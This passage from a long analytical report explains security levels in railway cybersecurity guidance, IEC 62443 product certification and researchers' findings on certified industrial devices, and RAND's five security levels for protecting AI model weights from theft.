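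The groups do not specify the different treatment that insiders need. It would presumably have to limit what one person can do, for example by requiring a second technician to confirm a change to the interlocking's program. A team could record such measures as additions outside the level, as the guideline allows.

### The 2025 revision

EUG, OCORA and EULYNX's *ERORAT Guideline* (2025), named after the groups' risk assessment spreadsheet, removes the attacker list, the matrix, the ceiling and the location factor. The revision history gives no reason. The process overview still mentions defining the "maximum attacker type", but none of the detailed steps uses it.

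The target now comes from risk. Experts score the system's exposure and vulnerability from 1 to 3, and the spreadsheet converts the two scores into a likelihood from 1 to 5. They rate the impact separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability, in categories from D (lowest) to A (highest). Then:

risk = likelihood + impact − 1

A fixed table converts each risk into a level. In the groups' example, a threat has a likelihood of 2 and impacts of C for confidentiality, A for integrity and D for availability. Counting D to A as 1 to 4, the risks are 3, 5 and 2, which the table converts to levels 2, 3 and 1. The team has also noted which of the three effects each foundational requirement could reduce. Identification could reduce the effects on confidentiality and availability, so it gets level 2, the higher of those two levels. For this threat, the levels for all seven requirements are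 (2,2,0,2,2,1,1).

This vector omits the threat's worst effect, the 3 for integrity, because the example does not assign it to any foundational requirement. Another threat supplies the missing level, so the zone's final vector is (3,3,3,2,3,3,1), the German default with confidentiality one level higher. In a real assessment, a blank spreadsheet cell could leave the most serious damage out of the target levels.

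The new formula brings back the estimate of likelihood that the German engineers had avoided. It also ends the argument over exclusions, but teams still have to make the same judgement. A team that doesn't believe state attackers are a threat can now build that belief into a low exposure score, where a reviewer may find it harder to spot.

In both versions, the target level mainly preselects measures. The team may leave out a requirement if the risk assessment shows that the zone does not need it, and a target of IEC SL 3 does not automatically require a certificate for that level.

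Experts from Europe's Rail (EU-Rail), the EU's railway research partnership, worked with railway operators and suppliers to apply the revised method to a generic signalling architecture in January 2026. According to EU-Rail's *Detailed Risk Assessment* (2026), the initial risk was very high, and the planned countermeasures reduce it to medium, which the partnership accepts. The guideline's default limit is one step stricter, at low. EU-Rail also assigns the same risk to every zone and conduit. This makes the result easy to reuse in other projects but gives up the main benefit of zones, protecting some equipment more strongly than the rest.

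### TS 50701 and IEC 63452

The railway groups based their process on CLC/TS 50701, a technical specification from CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards. The specification adapts IEC 62443 to signalling, trains and fixed installations. CENELEC's *A major step for railways cybersecurity* (2021) announced the first edition, which makes the railway's duty holder responsible for keeping the remaining risk acceptable. CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2023) replaced that edition in August 2023.

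Under TS 50701, the team sets target levels through a detailed risk assessment, in which it identifies threats and vulnerabilities and rates impact and likelihood. An ENISA guide based on the specification has teams propose a target earlier, while defining the zones, according to Industrial Cyber's *ENISA releases guidance on building cybersecurity zones and conduits for railway systems*. CENELEC lets its members keep conflicting national standards in force, and DIN still lists the 2015 edition of the German guideline. A German railway can therefore find two official documents that set targets in different ways.

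IEC 63452 is meant to turn the European specification into an international standard. All 23 voting members of the responsible IEC committee approved the project in May 2022 (Benoliel, 2023). Voting on the 283-page draft closed on 17 October 2025. IEC's project record, *Railway applications*, shows that the draft went forward for registration as a final draft on 7 November. Germany held its public consultation from June to August 2026. IEC and CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2025) gives 15 February 2027 as the forecast publication date for the European edition.

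The draft's risk assessment has seven stages, ZR-01 to ZR-07, which closely follow the seven requirements of Part 3-2 and end with the asset owner's approval. The detailed assessment offers three ways to justify the requirements for a zone: applying a code of practice, adopting those of a comparable reference system, or evaluating the risk explicitly. EU law already allows the same three methods for showing that a railway is safe, so railway engineers and safety authorities know them well. An operator with a standard interlocking could adopt an accepted set of requirements without having to make an argument about attackers.

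For explicit evaluation, an informative annex gives four worked examples, each with its own impact and likelihood scales, so two railways may still reach different targets for the same equipment. Unlike the earlier methods, the draft has an annex on how to protect conduits, which Deutsche Bahn's engineers had to work out for themselves, and requires railways to update the risk assessment during operation.

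## Product certification and what researchers found in certified devices

A railway or chemical plant that has set its target levels must find equipment with matching capability levels. Staggs (2024), in *Why Security Level 2 of Industrial Control System Components?*, gives buyers three options: trust the supplier, build a team that can judge products, or buy only products that an independent body has certified. The solvent company has nobody who could evaluate a controller, so it has to rely on the supplier's word or a certificate.

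ISASecure, which ISA founded in 2007 and still owns, has certified industrial products since 2010, according to ISA (2026). It writes the rules, and independent certification bodies carry out the assessments.

### What ISASecure assesses

ISASecure's *Building Secure Foundations and Strengthening Your Business Relationships through ISA/IEC 62443 Certifications* lists five certification schemes, four for suppliers and one for asset owners. Staggs's slides show which parts of the standard each one is based on.

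| Scheme | Subject | Parts of IEC 62443 | Available since |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDLA | Supplier's development process | 4-1 | July 2014 |
| SSA | Complete control system | 3-3, 4-1, 4-2 | October 2018 |
| CSA | Single component | 4-1, 4-2 | August 2019 |
| ICSA | Component for the industrial internet of things | 4-1, 4-2 and 16 extensions | December 2022 |
| ACSSA | Installed site | 2-1, 2-4, 3-2, 3-3 | Planned for early 2025 |

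A supplier that wants a component certified first needs a certificate for its development process. Staggs says ISASecure requires maturity level 3 or 4 on the series' four-level scale. At level 3, the supplier has documented its process and follows it consistently. At level 4, it also uses measurements to improve the process. Among other things, the auditors check how well the supplier protects the secret keys it uses to sign software.

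The assessor then checks the technical functions. *Qualitative Analysis for Validating IEC 62443-4-2 Requirements in DevSecOps* (Göttel, Kabir-Querrec and colleagues, 2023) describes this step from the point of view of ABB, a supplier. ISASecure specifies how the assessor must confirm each requirement in Part 4-2, and only some requirements call for an independent test.

In an early version of this specification, the assessor mostly read documents, according to Dale Peterson's *Validation Columns in ISCI Embedded Device Security Specification* (2010). Nearly every activity began by telling the assessor to verify that the user or design documents included evidence. ISASecure has revised its specifications several times since, so this may have changed.

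To complete the assessment, the certifier scans the product for flaws listed in a US government database of known vulnerabilities. The security level helps determine whether the supplier must correct certain flaws or only report them. For embedded devices such as controllers, the supplier also sends the product malformed and excessive traffic to see whether it keeps working. Göttel and colleagues note that the certification body does not repeat these robustness tests during its audit.

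A scanner of this kind finds only previously reported flaws. The robustness tests can reveal programming errors that crash a controller, but a controller that survives a flood of traffic may still accept commands from anyone.

### One requirement from text to verdict

The testing company Bureau Veritas, working outside ISASecure's schemes, assessed the Civil Infrastructure Platform (CIP) against Part 4-2. CIP is a Linux base on which suppliers build industrial devices. The assessment is public and shows how an assessor reaches a verdict. *CIP IEC-62443-4-2 Foundational Requirement-3 Assessment details* (Kumar, Nieddu and Balakumar, 2025) records the results for system integrity.

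One of the requirements concerns software updates. At IEC SL 1 an embedded device only has to support updates. From IEC SL 2 it must also check, before installing an update, that the file is unaltered and comes from the right source. The assessment of this enhancement, EDR 3.10 RE 1, went as follows:

1. CIP supports signed updates, and its update program verifies the file's checksums before installation.
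2. As evidence, the project supplied a corrupted update file, which the program should reject before installation starts.
3. The verdict is "Met".
4. A supplier that builds a device on CIP can reuse the mechanism but must create its own signing keys.

The test is narrower than the requirement, because a checksum without a signature would also catch a corrupted file. To test whether the device checks the source, the assessor would have to offer it an intact update signed with the wrong key. CIP's instructions for testing the start-up process include a similar case, in which the device refuses to start if an unauthorised key signed its firmware. The update program might well pass the same test, but the published evidence doesn't show that it does.

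Of the 29 entries for system integrity, 14 are "Met". The other 15 are not applicable, out of scope or covered under another entry. Tamper resistance, for example, depends on hardware that a software platform doesn't have, so the device maker must provide it. A supplier that advertises a CIP-based controller therefore can't rely on the platform's result alone, and a buyer needs to see which requirements the assessor left to someone else.

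CIP had no test of its own for one requirement, input validation. Bureau Veritas tested it with a commercial tool that sends malformed messages, and the platform passed. The test covered four standard network protocols with public specifications.

### How many products reach each level

In September 2026, ISASecure's *ISA/IEC 62443-4-2 Certified Components* had 97 entries. Five were at IEC SL 3 and none at IEC SL 4.

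| Level | Older scheme for embedded devices (EDSA) | Current component scheme (CSA) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 34 | 66 |
| 2 | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 42 | 55 | 97 |

Each entry is a certificate, and one product can have several. Honeywell's C300 controller has seven, for successive releases. The first six are at Level 1, and the latest, from 2022, is at Level 2. The oldest entries date from 2011, long before Part 4-2 existed, so their levels can't be based on its requirements.

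The five entries at IEC SL 3 cover four products: a GE power controller in two versions, a Saia-Burgess controller, a Bitron remote terminal unit for street cabinets, and a Cervello security platform for railways. All five date from the end of 2023 or later.

Hardware requirements and limited demand may explain why so few products go this far. A supplier can add some functions with new software, but from IEC SL 3 a component must protect its passwords and keys in hardware, as the dataset *IEC 62443 4-2* shows. An older controller without a suitable chip would need a redesign. Customers may also accept a lower level, since Staggs reports that major oil and gas companies require at least IEC SL 2. IEC SL 4 also requires keeping audit records on media that nobody can overwrite, which few plants are likely to request.

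ISASecure's component list has no product at IEC SL 4, but one could exist elsewhere. The list does not include complete control systems, and other bodies also issue certificates. For example, Phoenix Contact (2025) announced that TÜV Rheinland had certified a family of network switches at IEC SL 2.

### The case for IEC SL 2

ISASecure's white paper on IEC SL 2 as a minimum argues that IEC SL 1 covers only accidents and that the basic requirements are too generic. Suppliers can meet them in different and sometimes outdated ways, so two components certified at IEC SL 1 may not work together securely. The paper then goes through the 43 requirements and enhancements that IEC SL 2 adds.

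| Group | At IEC SL 1 | Added at IEC SL 2 | Main functions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication | 10 | 6 | Separate identities for people and wireless devices; components prove their identity; rules for certificates and keys |
| Use control | 12 | 11 | Limits on what software and devices may do; roles the owner can adjust; ending remote sessions; protected test sockets; checks on code loaded from outside; synchronised clocks |
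| System integrity | 16 | 20 | Checks on the source of messages, software, updates and start-up code; storage for trusted keys; protected sessions and logs; tamper detection; reports on the version of malware protection |
| Data confidentiality | 2 | 1 | Erasing protected data when a device leaves service |
| Restricted data flow | 3 | 1 | Blocking all traffic except what the owner permits |
| Timely response to events | 1 | 1 | Continuous monitoring |
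| Resource availability | 6 | 3 | Limiting the effects of message floods; checking backups before restoring them; support for an equipment inventory |
| All | 50 | 43 | |

Nearly half of the additions concern system integrity. Across all groups, eleven additions are checks that code comes from its supplier. At IEC SL 1, a device may check only that its software matches a stored value. An attacker who alters the solvent plant's controller software can recalculate that value and replace the stored one. With a digital signature, the attacker would also need the supplier's secret key.

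Many of these functions depend on one another. A controller can verify a signature only if it already has a trusted key. Many controllers have no internet connection, so the supplier has to install that key at the factory.

ISASecure bases its argument on what each function does and which well-known attacks it hinders. The argument is persuasive for replay attacks, in which an intruder records a valid command and sends it again later, because the added session protection is designed to make the recorded command useless. But it doesn't establish how often a certified product's implementation resists an attacker.

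The recommendation has had little visible effect on the list. In March 2024, a month after the white paper, Staggs reported that a third of all ISASecure certificates were at IEC SL 2 or IEC SL 3. In September 2026 the share among components was 31 of 97, or 32%. Of the 21 entries dated 2025, 19 are at IEC SL 1. However, seven of those 19 are variants from one group of companies, and others renew earlier certificates. Suppliers evidently still find buyers for IEC SL 1 products.

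### From a certified product to an assessed site

A component certificate covers only a capability level. Suppose the solvent company buys a firewall certified at IEC SL 2, which can block all traffic except what the company permits. During a fault, an engineer adds a rule that lets everything through and forgets to remove it. The firewall's capability level is unchanged, but the plant no longer achieves IEC SL 2 for restricted data flow.

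Several companies must act before a security capability becomes an achieved security level. In ISAGCA's *Security Lifecycles in the ISA/IEC 62443 Series* (2020), the integrator installs and verifies the technical measures. The asset owner validates its procedures, changes the login details and approves the handover. During operation, the owner periodically reassesses the measures, while the maintenance provider watches for new threats and vulnerabilities. Only one of these later checks would reveal the forgotten firewall rule.

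ISASecure's newer scheme for installed sites covers this stage. As Staggs outlined it in 2024, the assessor checks 345 requirements from four parts of the series. The requirements cover the owner's security program, the work of integrators and maintenance providers, the risk assessment and the technical functions. Assessors must take a three-day course and have suitable education and experience, and their companies must be accredited.

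The planned result was a pass or a fail. An insurer could learn from a pass that the site conforms to the standard, but not necessarily which level each zone has achieved. The assessment still comes much closer to measuring an achieved level than any product certificate does, because an assessor who visits the solvent plant can look for the firewall rule.

ISAGCA also describes security program ratings, which cover the protection of a system in operation. Like security levels, these ratings have target, capability and achieved values. At the time, the method was planned for Part 2-2, which ISA announced five years later.

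### The 2023 study of installed devices

A product certificate or site assessment helps little if a certified function is easy to break. Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari examined this problem in OT:ICEFALL, a study of 45 product families from ten major suppliers, including Emerson, Honeywell, Siemens and Yokogawa. Wetzels and dos Santos worked for Forescout, a security company, and the team chose products common in the networks of Forescout's customers. The sample therefore represents equipment already in use better than it represents the newest models.

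The researchers read the manuals, recorded the traffic to and from each device and took the software apart to understand the suppliers' own protocols. For each protocol they asked whether it:

- restricted access to the right users
- kept sensitive data secret
- protected messages from changes
- could be used to stop the system

They paid particular attention to dangerous operations, such as stopping a controller or replacing its program. A second person checked every finding.

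Every product family had at least one trivial flaw, and the team reported 53 in total. The largest group exposed login details, for example because a device sent passwords unencrypted or had fixed ones built in. Others let an intruder change settings or firmware, run their own code or bypass the login. Among the devices whose update mechanism the team could examine, 78% lacked signed firmware.

Only 17% of devices had a key switch with separate positions for running and programming, like the one the solvent company uses as a compensating countermeasure. Even with such a switch, an intruder could attack during legitimate maintenance, when it is in the programming position, because none of the examined systems required a signature on the control program.

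#### How many were certified

Wetzels and colleagues found that 74% of the products held at least one security certificate. That figure covers ISASecure's component and system schemes, as well as Achilles (a communication test similar to Part 4-2 but not based on it) and CSPN (a French government scheme). The share certified to IEC 62443 was therefore probably lower, but the paper doesn't report it separately. Some other products carried claims of IEC 62443 security, in some cases up to IEC SL 3 or IEC SL 4, without a certificate to support them.

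The researchers conclude that the certified products had flaws the standards should have caught. This is only partly fair to the certifiers. An unsigned firmware update is a serious weakness, but IEC SL 1 does not require a device to check where an update comes from, so a device with this weakness can still be correctly certified at that level. A missing login is different, because Part 4-2 requires a login at every level on each interface that people can use.

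#### Why certification missed the flaws

The assessment may leave out the vulnerable part of a product. The supplier and certifier agree on what to evaluate, and the researchers found that the agreed scope often excluded the supplier's own engineering functions or third-party networking software, which an intruder can still attack.

Many assessments also confirm only that a function is present. The study describes an engineering interface that prompts for a password, so an assessor concludes that it has a login. But only the software on the engineer's computer checks the password, so an intruder who sends commands directly to the controller doesn't need one.

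Tests with malformed traffic work well for open protocols, because the assessor knows what a correct message looks like. For a supplier's own protocol, an assessor without the specification or source code would first have to reconstruct the protocol. OT:ICEFALL did this, but a certifier working for a fixed fee may not have the time. Vague definitions of the attacker also leave the assessor unsure how hard to try.

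#### What the suppliers answered

The suppliers disputed several findings. Wetzels and colleagues accepted the supplier's view in fewer than five cases. Between 11 and 14 issues, most involving two suppliers, remained unresolved, and the researchers published them anyway. One supplier never responded.

Some suppliers argued that an insecure option they keep for compatibility with older equipment is not a vulnerability. Yokogawa declined to register the unsigned firmware in one of its product lines as a flaw, and Emerson rejected five findings. Suppliers also often advise owners to protect the network around a device and monitor it. This is consistent with the standard, which lets another part of the system make up for what a component lacks. But owners can compensate for a weakness only if the supplier discloses it, and the researchers found that suppliers were often reluctant to do so.

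The suppliers and researchers also disagreed about when to disclose flaws. Some suppliers wanted to wait for a fix, because announcing a flaw without one could help attackers. The researchers replied that the flaw is in the plant whether or not anyone announces it. Both arguments have some merit, but an owner who knows about a flaw can at least disconnect the device or restrict access to it.

No certifier appears to have answered the study publicly.

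#### Later certificates

Some of the suppliers have since certified newer products. A Saia-Burgess controller reached IEC SL 3 in January 2024. The study covered an older Saia-Burgess family, which the researchers found exposed on the internet more often than any other. It also covered Emerson's Ovation family, and ISASecure lists two newer Ovation controllers, certified in September 2023 and December 2024, at Level 1. A buyer can't conclude from Level 1 that these controllers check the source of their updates, though they may well do so.

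### New evaluation methods and the Cyber Resilience Act

Since the study, standards bodies have begun to prescribe how assessors should evaluate components. CENELEC's *CLC/IEC TS 62443-6-2:2025* (2025) sets out a method for evaluating them against Part 4-2 that combines reading documents, examining the products of the supplier's development process, evaluating the design and testing security. The supplier must also describe the environment where it expects customers to use the component and the threats it considered there.

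The draft European amendment to Part 4-2 would add such a method to the standard. If the European Commission cites the amended standard under the Cyber Resilience Act, products that comply with it will be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the law. The public enquiry closed on 5 June 2026, and the text may still change before publication.

CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026) says the requirements can help make assessment results comparable. Each requirement has acceptance criteria, rules on when it applies and a list of suitable evidence. Under the draft, evaluators reach a verdict either by "checking", which is a simple comparison, such as whether a document contains the required list, or by "examining", which is analysis that uses their expertise.

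The draft also makes security testing more explicit. It groups tests into modules, each with an aim, a method and pass criteria, and a component must pass every module that applies to it. In some tests, the tester receives login details and direct access to the product. According to the draft, these tests can reveal vulnerabilities that a tester without a login would miss.

These changes address part of what went wrong in the OT:ICEFALL products. To assess the basic login requirement, an evaluator would need a list of every physical or logical interface that someone can reach from outside. This would make it harder for a supplier to leave its engineering interface out of the assessment. An evaluator who examined that interface properly should also notice that the password check runs only on the engineer's computer.

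A component may still rely on its surroundings to meet a requirement. The draft renames compensating countermeasures "supporting measures", and the supplier must document what the rest of the system has to provide. A controller with a weak login could therefore comply on the assumption that it sits behind a firewall. The solvent company would have to read the documentation and install that firewall to get the protection the certificate assumes.

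The amendment would change how an evaluator decides whether a component meets each requirement, but the component would still earn its level by meeting the requirements assigned to that level. The draft defines a test grade as a set of test modules and does not mention an attacker in the definition.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) wants its most critical equipment to meet requirements beyond the existing security levels. In August 2026, ISA announced that ISASecure was developing a separate certification scheme with the agency for controllers in national security systems. The scheme draws on the requirements of Part 4-2 and six more technical requirements that the NSA published in 2025. The NSA would count a certificate as evidence when deciding whether to put a controller on its list of approved products.

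A direct test of IEC SL 3 would look more like the OT:ICEFALL research. The certifier would give specialists in industrial systems a moderate budget and a fixed period, let them attack any interface they could reach, and publish what they tried. No ISASecure product scheme described here requires this. A component certificate at IEC SL 3 shows that an assessor found the listed functions and that the supplier followed an approved development process, but not that attackers of the kind named in the definition tried to break in and failed.

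## RAND's five security levels for AI model weights

AI companies also rank security by the attacker, but they do so to protect a model's weights, a file of the numbers it learned in training. The weights encode the model's abilities, so anyone who copies them can run it. RAND, a non-profit US research organisation, published five levels for protecting weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). In this report, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues describe five classes of attack operation and propose a security level to match each one. The later *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is named after the highest level.

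### Why a theft can't be undone

Published estimates put the cost of training at about $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who steals finished weights avoids that expense. The thief still needs computers to run the model and a description of its architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. In 2024, running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (word fragments), or at most about two-thirds of a cent per thousand words. The RAND report mistakenly gives this as the price of a single word.

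After a break-in, a company can change its passwords but cannot control the stolen weights. The thief can copy them and run the model without the company's filters or monitoring. SecurityWeek points out that an attacker can take the weights without altering the original, so the company may not notice the theft. Nevo and colleagues count at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. They cite press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

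The levels cover only theft, copying and mimicry of a model, such as training another model on its answers. They don't cover tampering with a model, taking it offline or misusing it through its public interface. Their only goal is secrecy, which ranked low among the solvent plant's security goals.

RAND chose weights partly because they are easier to protect than an AI company's other secrets. The weights of the most advanced models take up terabytes, so copying them takes time and is easier to detect, whereas an engineer can memorize a model's architecture. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* later adapted the framework to such knowledge. Models whose weights a company has already published are out of scope, since guarding one copy would achieve nothing.

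### Five classes of attack operation

Nevo and colleagues classify attacks by operational capacity (OC).

| Class | People | Skill | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | 1 | Limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
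| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4, standard operations by leading institutions | 100 | Experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
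| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 | Years ahead of public knowledge in these fields | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure built up over decades, and the same state resources |

The figures are rough upper limits, and each class includes the capabilities of all the classes below it. The names are only examples, and if a name conflicts with a description, the description takes precedence. This avoids the confusion that "hacktivist" and "nation state" cause in suppliers' guides to IEC 62443.

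The classes describe operations rather than organisations. A capable hacker group that attacks thousands of companies indiscriminately is running an OC2 operation, but if it spends months on one company, the operation is OC3. A leading state can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. An AI company therefore has to estimate both whether a government is interested in it and how high it ranks among that government's targets.

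OC3 also includes insiders, such as a disgruntled researcher, who don't have a team of ten or $1 million but can already reach sensitive systems. RAND groups them with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. A company that wants to reach RAND SL3 needs both sets of measures, even if it worries only about criminals.

### What "thwart" means

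Each level is a claim about the attack class with the same number.

| Level | Attack class | Claim about the system |
|---|---|---|
| RAND SL1 | OC1 | Can likely thwart these attempts |
| RAND SL2 | OC2 | Can likely thwart most of these efforts |
| RAND SL3 | OC3 | Can likely thwart these attackers |
| RAND SL4 | OC4 | Can likely thwart most of these operations |
| RAND SL5 | OC5 | "Could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of these operations |

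The report doesn't define "thwart" or give a percentage for "likely". Given the report's scope, "thwart" presumably means preventing the operation from obtaining the weights. The claim for RAND SL5 is much weaker than the others, since a plausible claim can be false. The same chapter also describes a RAND SL5 system as "protected from" top-priority operations, but the weaker wording fits the report's evidence better.

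The definitions also don't cover repeated attacks. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of stopping any one OC4 operation, which most people would call likely. If ten such operations target it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%.

### The link with IEC 62443

Nevo and colleagues mention IEC 62443 once in their discussion of the levels, alongside FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic devices, and SLSA, a framework for software supply chains. They give all three as examples of frameworks that cover a narrow type of system and so can be more concrete than general ones. They consider their own approach closer to these than to general frameworks.

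*Securing AI Model Weights* doesn't say that its levels, or the abbreviation "SL", came from IEC 62443, and it doesn't list the standard among the frameworks used for the report's structure, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and MITRE ATT&CK. One reason it gives for using levels is that AI companies had begun to publish safety policies with their own tiers, which often specified the attackers a model should withstand but not the security measures that would achieve this. IEC 62443 may have influenced the report indirectly, but the report contains no evidence that its levels were based on the standard.

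### 38 ways to steal a model

The authors interviewed 32 experts (31 according to their conclusion). Fourteen worked for leading AI companies, eight of them in security, and four more had worked for such companies before. Six were government security specialists, six came from the security industry and two specialised in insider threats.

The authors used the interviews and published literature to compile a list of 38 attack vectors, or methods of getting closer to the weights. They included a method if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real system, though not necessarily an AI company's. They also included methods that several experts knew from undisclosed cases, or that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely.

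| Category | Methods | A case cited in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw that had had a fix for over two years |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | An attacker tricked an Uber employee into giving up login details in 2022 |
| Undermining access control | 4 | The SolarWinds attackers forged login tokens for Microsoft's cloud |
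| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of data |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Researchers extracted part of a commercial language model |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Soviet spies eavesdropped on conversations from up to 1,600 feet away as early as 1947 |
| Physical access | 7 | Fake janitors installed devices that recorded keystrokes at a London bank |
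| Supply chain | 3 | Attackers reached the retailer Target through its heating and ventilation contractor |
| Human intelligence | 5 | US prosecutors accused two sailors in 2023 of passing military information to China for bribes |

The cases show that the methods have worked, but not how often they work or whether they would work against a well-defended AI company. Public cases are also a biased sample. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

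### One method across the five classes

The authors scored each method for each attack class from 1 to 5. The scores stand for ranges of probability:

- 1: up to 20%
- 2: 20–40%
- 3: 40–60%
- 4: 60–80%
- 5: over 80%

One of the methods is finding and exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about. This method scores 1 for OC1, 2 for OC2, 4 for OC3 and 5 for both OC4 and OC5. Market prices fit this pattern. A zero-day costs between $10,000 and $2.5 million, so an OC1 attacker can't afford one, an OC2 attacker can barely afford one of the cheapest, and an OC3 group has a much wider choice. States can find their own and keep them secret for longer. Stuxnet, the attack on Iran's uranium enrichment, used at least four zero-days.

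A score estimates the chance that a single operation using the method succeeds against an average technology company (about RAND SL1). Success means a direct step towards the weights, even if the attacker needs other methods to finish the theft. If a method targets a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the score is for a company that has that defence.

The scores also reflect whether the attacker would be willing to use the method. A large state could easily seize a data centre by force, but it would risk retaliation. Military takeover therefore scores 1 for OC4 and only 2 for OC5.

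It is less clear whose chance the scores measure. According to the explanation of the scores, they represent the most capable actor in each class, but the note under the table refers to an arbitrary one. The difference matters most for OC3, which includes actors with very different strengths, such as a researcher with a grudge and a gang of ten hackers.

Counting the scores in the authors' table shows how the threat grows from class to class.

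| Class | Methods with a score above 1 | Methods with a score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 10 | 0 |
| OC2 | 15 | 0 |
| OC3 | 29 | 2 |
| OC4 | 37 | 9 |
| OC5 | 38 | 20 |

The largest increase in usable methods is between OC2 and OC3. Nine methods score 1 for OC1 through OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, although RAND's text gives the number as eight. The nine include armed break-ins and candidate placement, in which a state trains someone to get hired by the target.

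### From scores to security measures

The authors used the scores to help decide where each security measure belongs. A measure against a particular method goes into the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that method. By this rule, defences against individual zero-days begin at RAND SL2, and defences against candidate placement begin at RAND SL4.

*Securing AI Model Weights* describes a method with a score of 1 as "likely infeasible", but the score can mean an almost one-in-five chance of success. A company at RAND SL3 may therefore lack a specific defence against a method that would quite often work on a weakly protected target. General measures, such as background checks, may still help.

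RAND used judgment in applying the rule, revising the lists in several rounds with the experts and adding measures that don't depend on any one method. The most important of these is probably the number of independent security layers, each meant to hold even if all the others fail. RAND SL3 requires two, RAND SL4 four and RAND SL5 eight. An attacker with two zero-days may get through one or two layers, while a state with 50 can get through more.

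The scores mostly describe attacks on a company at RAND SL1, so they help identify which attacks need a defence, but they can't show that the resulting lists work. To assess whether the measures at RAND SL3 would stop an OC3 group, RAND asked experts.

### Who can read the weights at each level

For each level, RAND describes a benchmark system, a set of measures that it estimates to be the minimum for that level. Each benchmark includes all the measures of the levels below it. The measures range from software updates to armed guards, and the rules on who can read the weights, and how, show the progression well.

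At RAND SL1, the company encrypts the weights and limits access to the relevant groups of employees. It logs which account opened the weights and when, but little prevents an authorised employee from copying them to a laptop.

At RAND SL2, the weights stay on servers. The whole relevant development team may have access, but each person must use a physical security key, and the company tracks down stray copies. SL2 doesn't cover insider threats, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.

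#### RAND SL3: no direct reading

At RAND SL3, even authorised employees can no longer read the weights directly. RAND suggests three kinds of interface:

- Reviewed functions: users can run the model or fine-tune it only through software that the security team has checked. A function that returns a single weight would fail the check, because someone could call it repeatedly until they had them all.
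- Limited output: researchers can run any code on the weights, but the system restricts how much data comes out.
- An isolated room: engineers can work freely on a computer with no outside connections, and nobody may carry storage devices in or out.

The benchmark allows up to 100 people to use the limited-output interface and 50 to use the isolated network. Only 20 people may copy the weights, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each copy.

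The protection from limiting output depends on the size of the weights and the number of accounts an attacker controls. In one of RAND's examples, each researcher may take out 1 gigabyte a month. If the weights take up 1 terabyte, one researcher would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to copy them. But the example allows for 50 accounts, and an attacker who controlled all of them would need only 20 months. A model can also work reasonably well with four bits per weight. If the original uses 16, the attacker needs to take out only a quarter as much data and could finish in five months.

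RAND recognises this problem and advises companies to assume that the useful part of the weights is at most a tenth of the file's size. It also suggests limiting total output to less than 1% of the weights' size per year, which is 10 gigabytes for this model. Fifty researchers using their full quotas would take out 600 gigabytes a year, so a company couldn't apply both the quotas and the annual limit.

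#### RAND SL4: limits in hardware

At RAND SL4, the company no longer relies on software to enforce the most important limits. It keeps the weights in a physically separate setup and restricts all outgoing traffic with hardware, such as cables that can carry only a little data. All requests to the model pass through simple devices that can't run arbitrary code. Changes to the interface's software take effect only after a delay, such as 24 hours, so an attacker with stolen accounts can't push one through overnight.

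RAND's example limit on total output is 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1,600 characters of text per second. That might be enough for one server but not for a data centre that runs a popular chatbot. RAND allows a protected setup to be anything from a single device to a whole data centre, so the same percentage could be harmless or crippling depending on the setup's size. RAND says that setting the threshold more accurately needs further research.

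#### RAND SL5: weights that nobody can extract

One of the two ways to store the weights under RAND SL5 is on a completely isolated network, from which no more than 50 gigabytes of data may leave per month. Several people must review and approve anything that leaves, and nobody may work on the system alone. For a 1-terabyte model, the 50-gigabyte cap is looser than the 5% limit at RAND SL4, but the SL4 limit still applies because each level includes the ones below it.

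The other option is a sealed device that holds the weights and can run or fine-tune the model but can't output them. Nobody at the company could read the weights, so a spy would gain little by bribing an employee to copy them. The authors modelled the device on the hardware security module, which uses secret keys without revealing them. They expect companies to use sealed devices for every model in production and the isolated network for training and some research.

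### What was not available in 2024

The authors knew of no implementation of the sealed device and left open how many such devices would work together during training. Their specification also calls for an enclosure at "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, which has only four levels.

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* concluded that no company could yet reach RAND SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. It estimated that some of the measures could take about five years to develop and deploy, even though it left out any that required novel research.

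RAND SL4 also depended on immature technology. One of its measures is confidential computing, in which the processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that runs approved code. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was important, but on graphics processors, which run most large models, it was not yet ready for production and did not protect against physical attacks. The authors also saw a large gap in checking the code inside graphics processors and network cards, and doubted that a standard cloud service could isolate the weights sufficiently.

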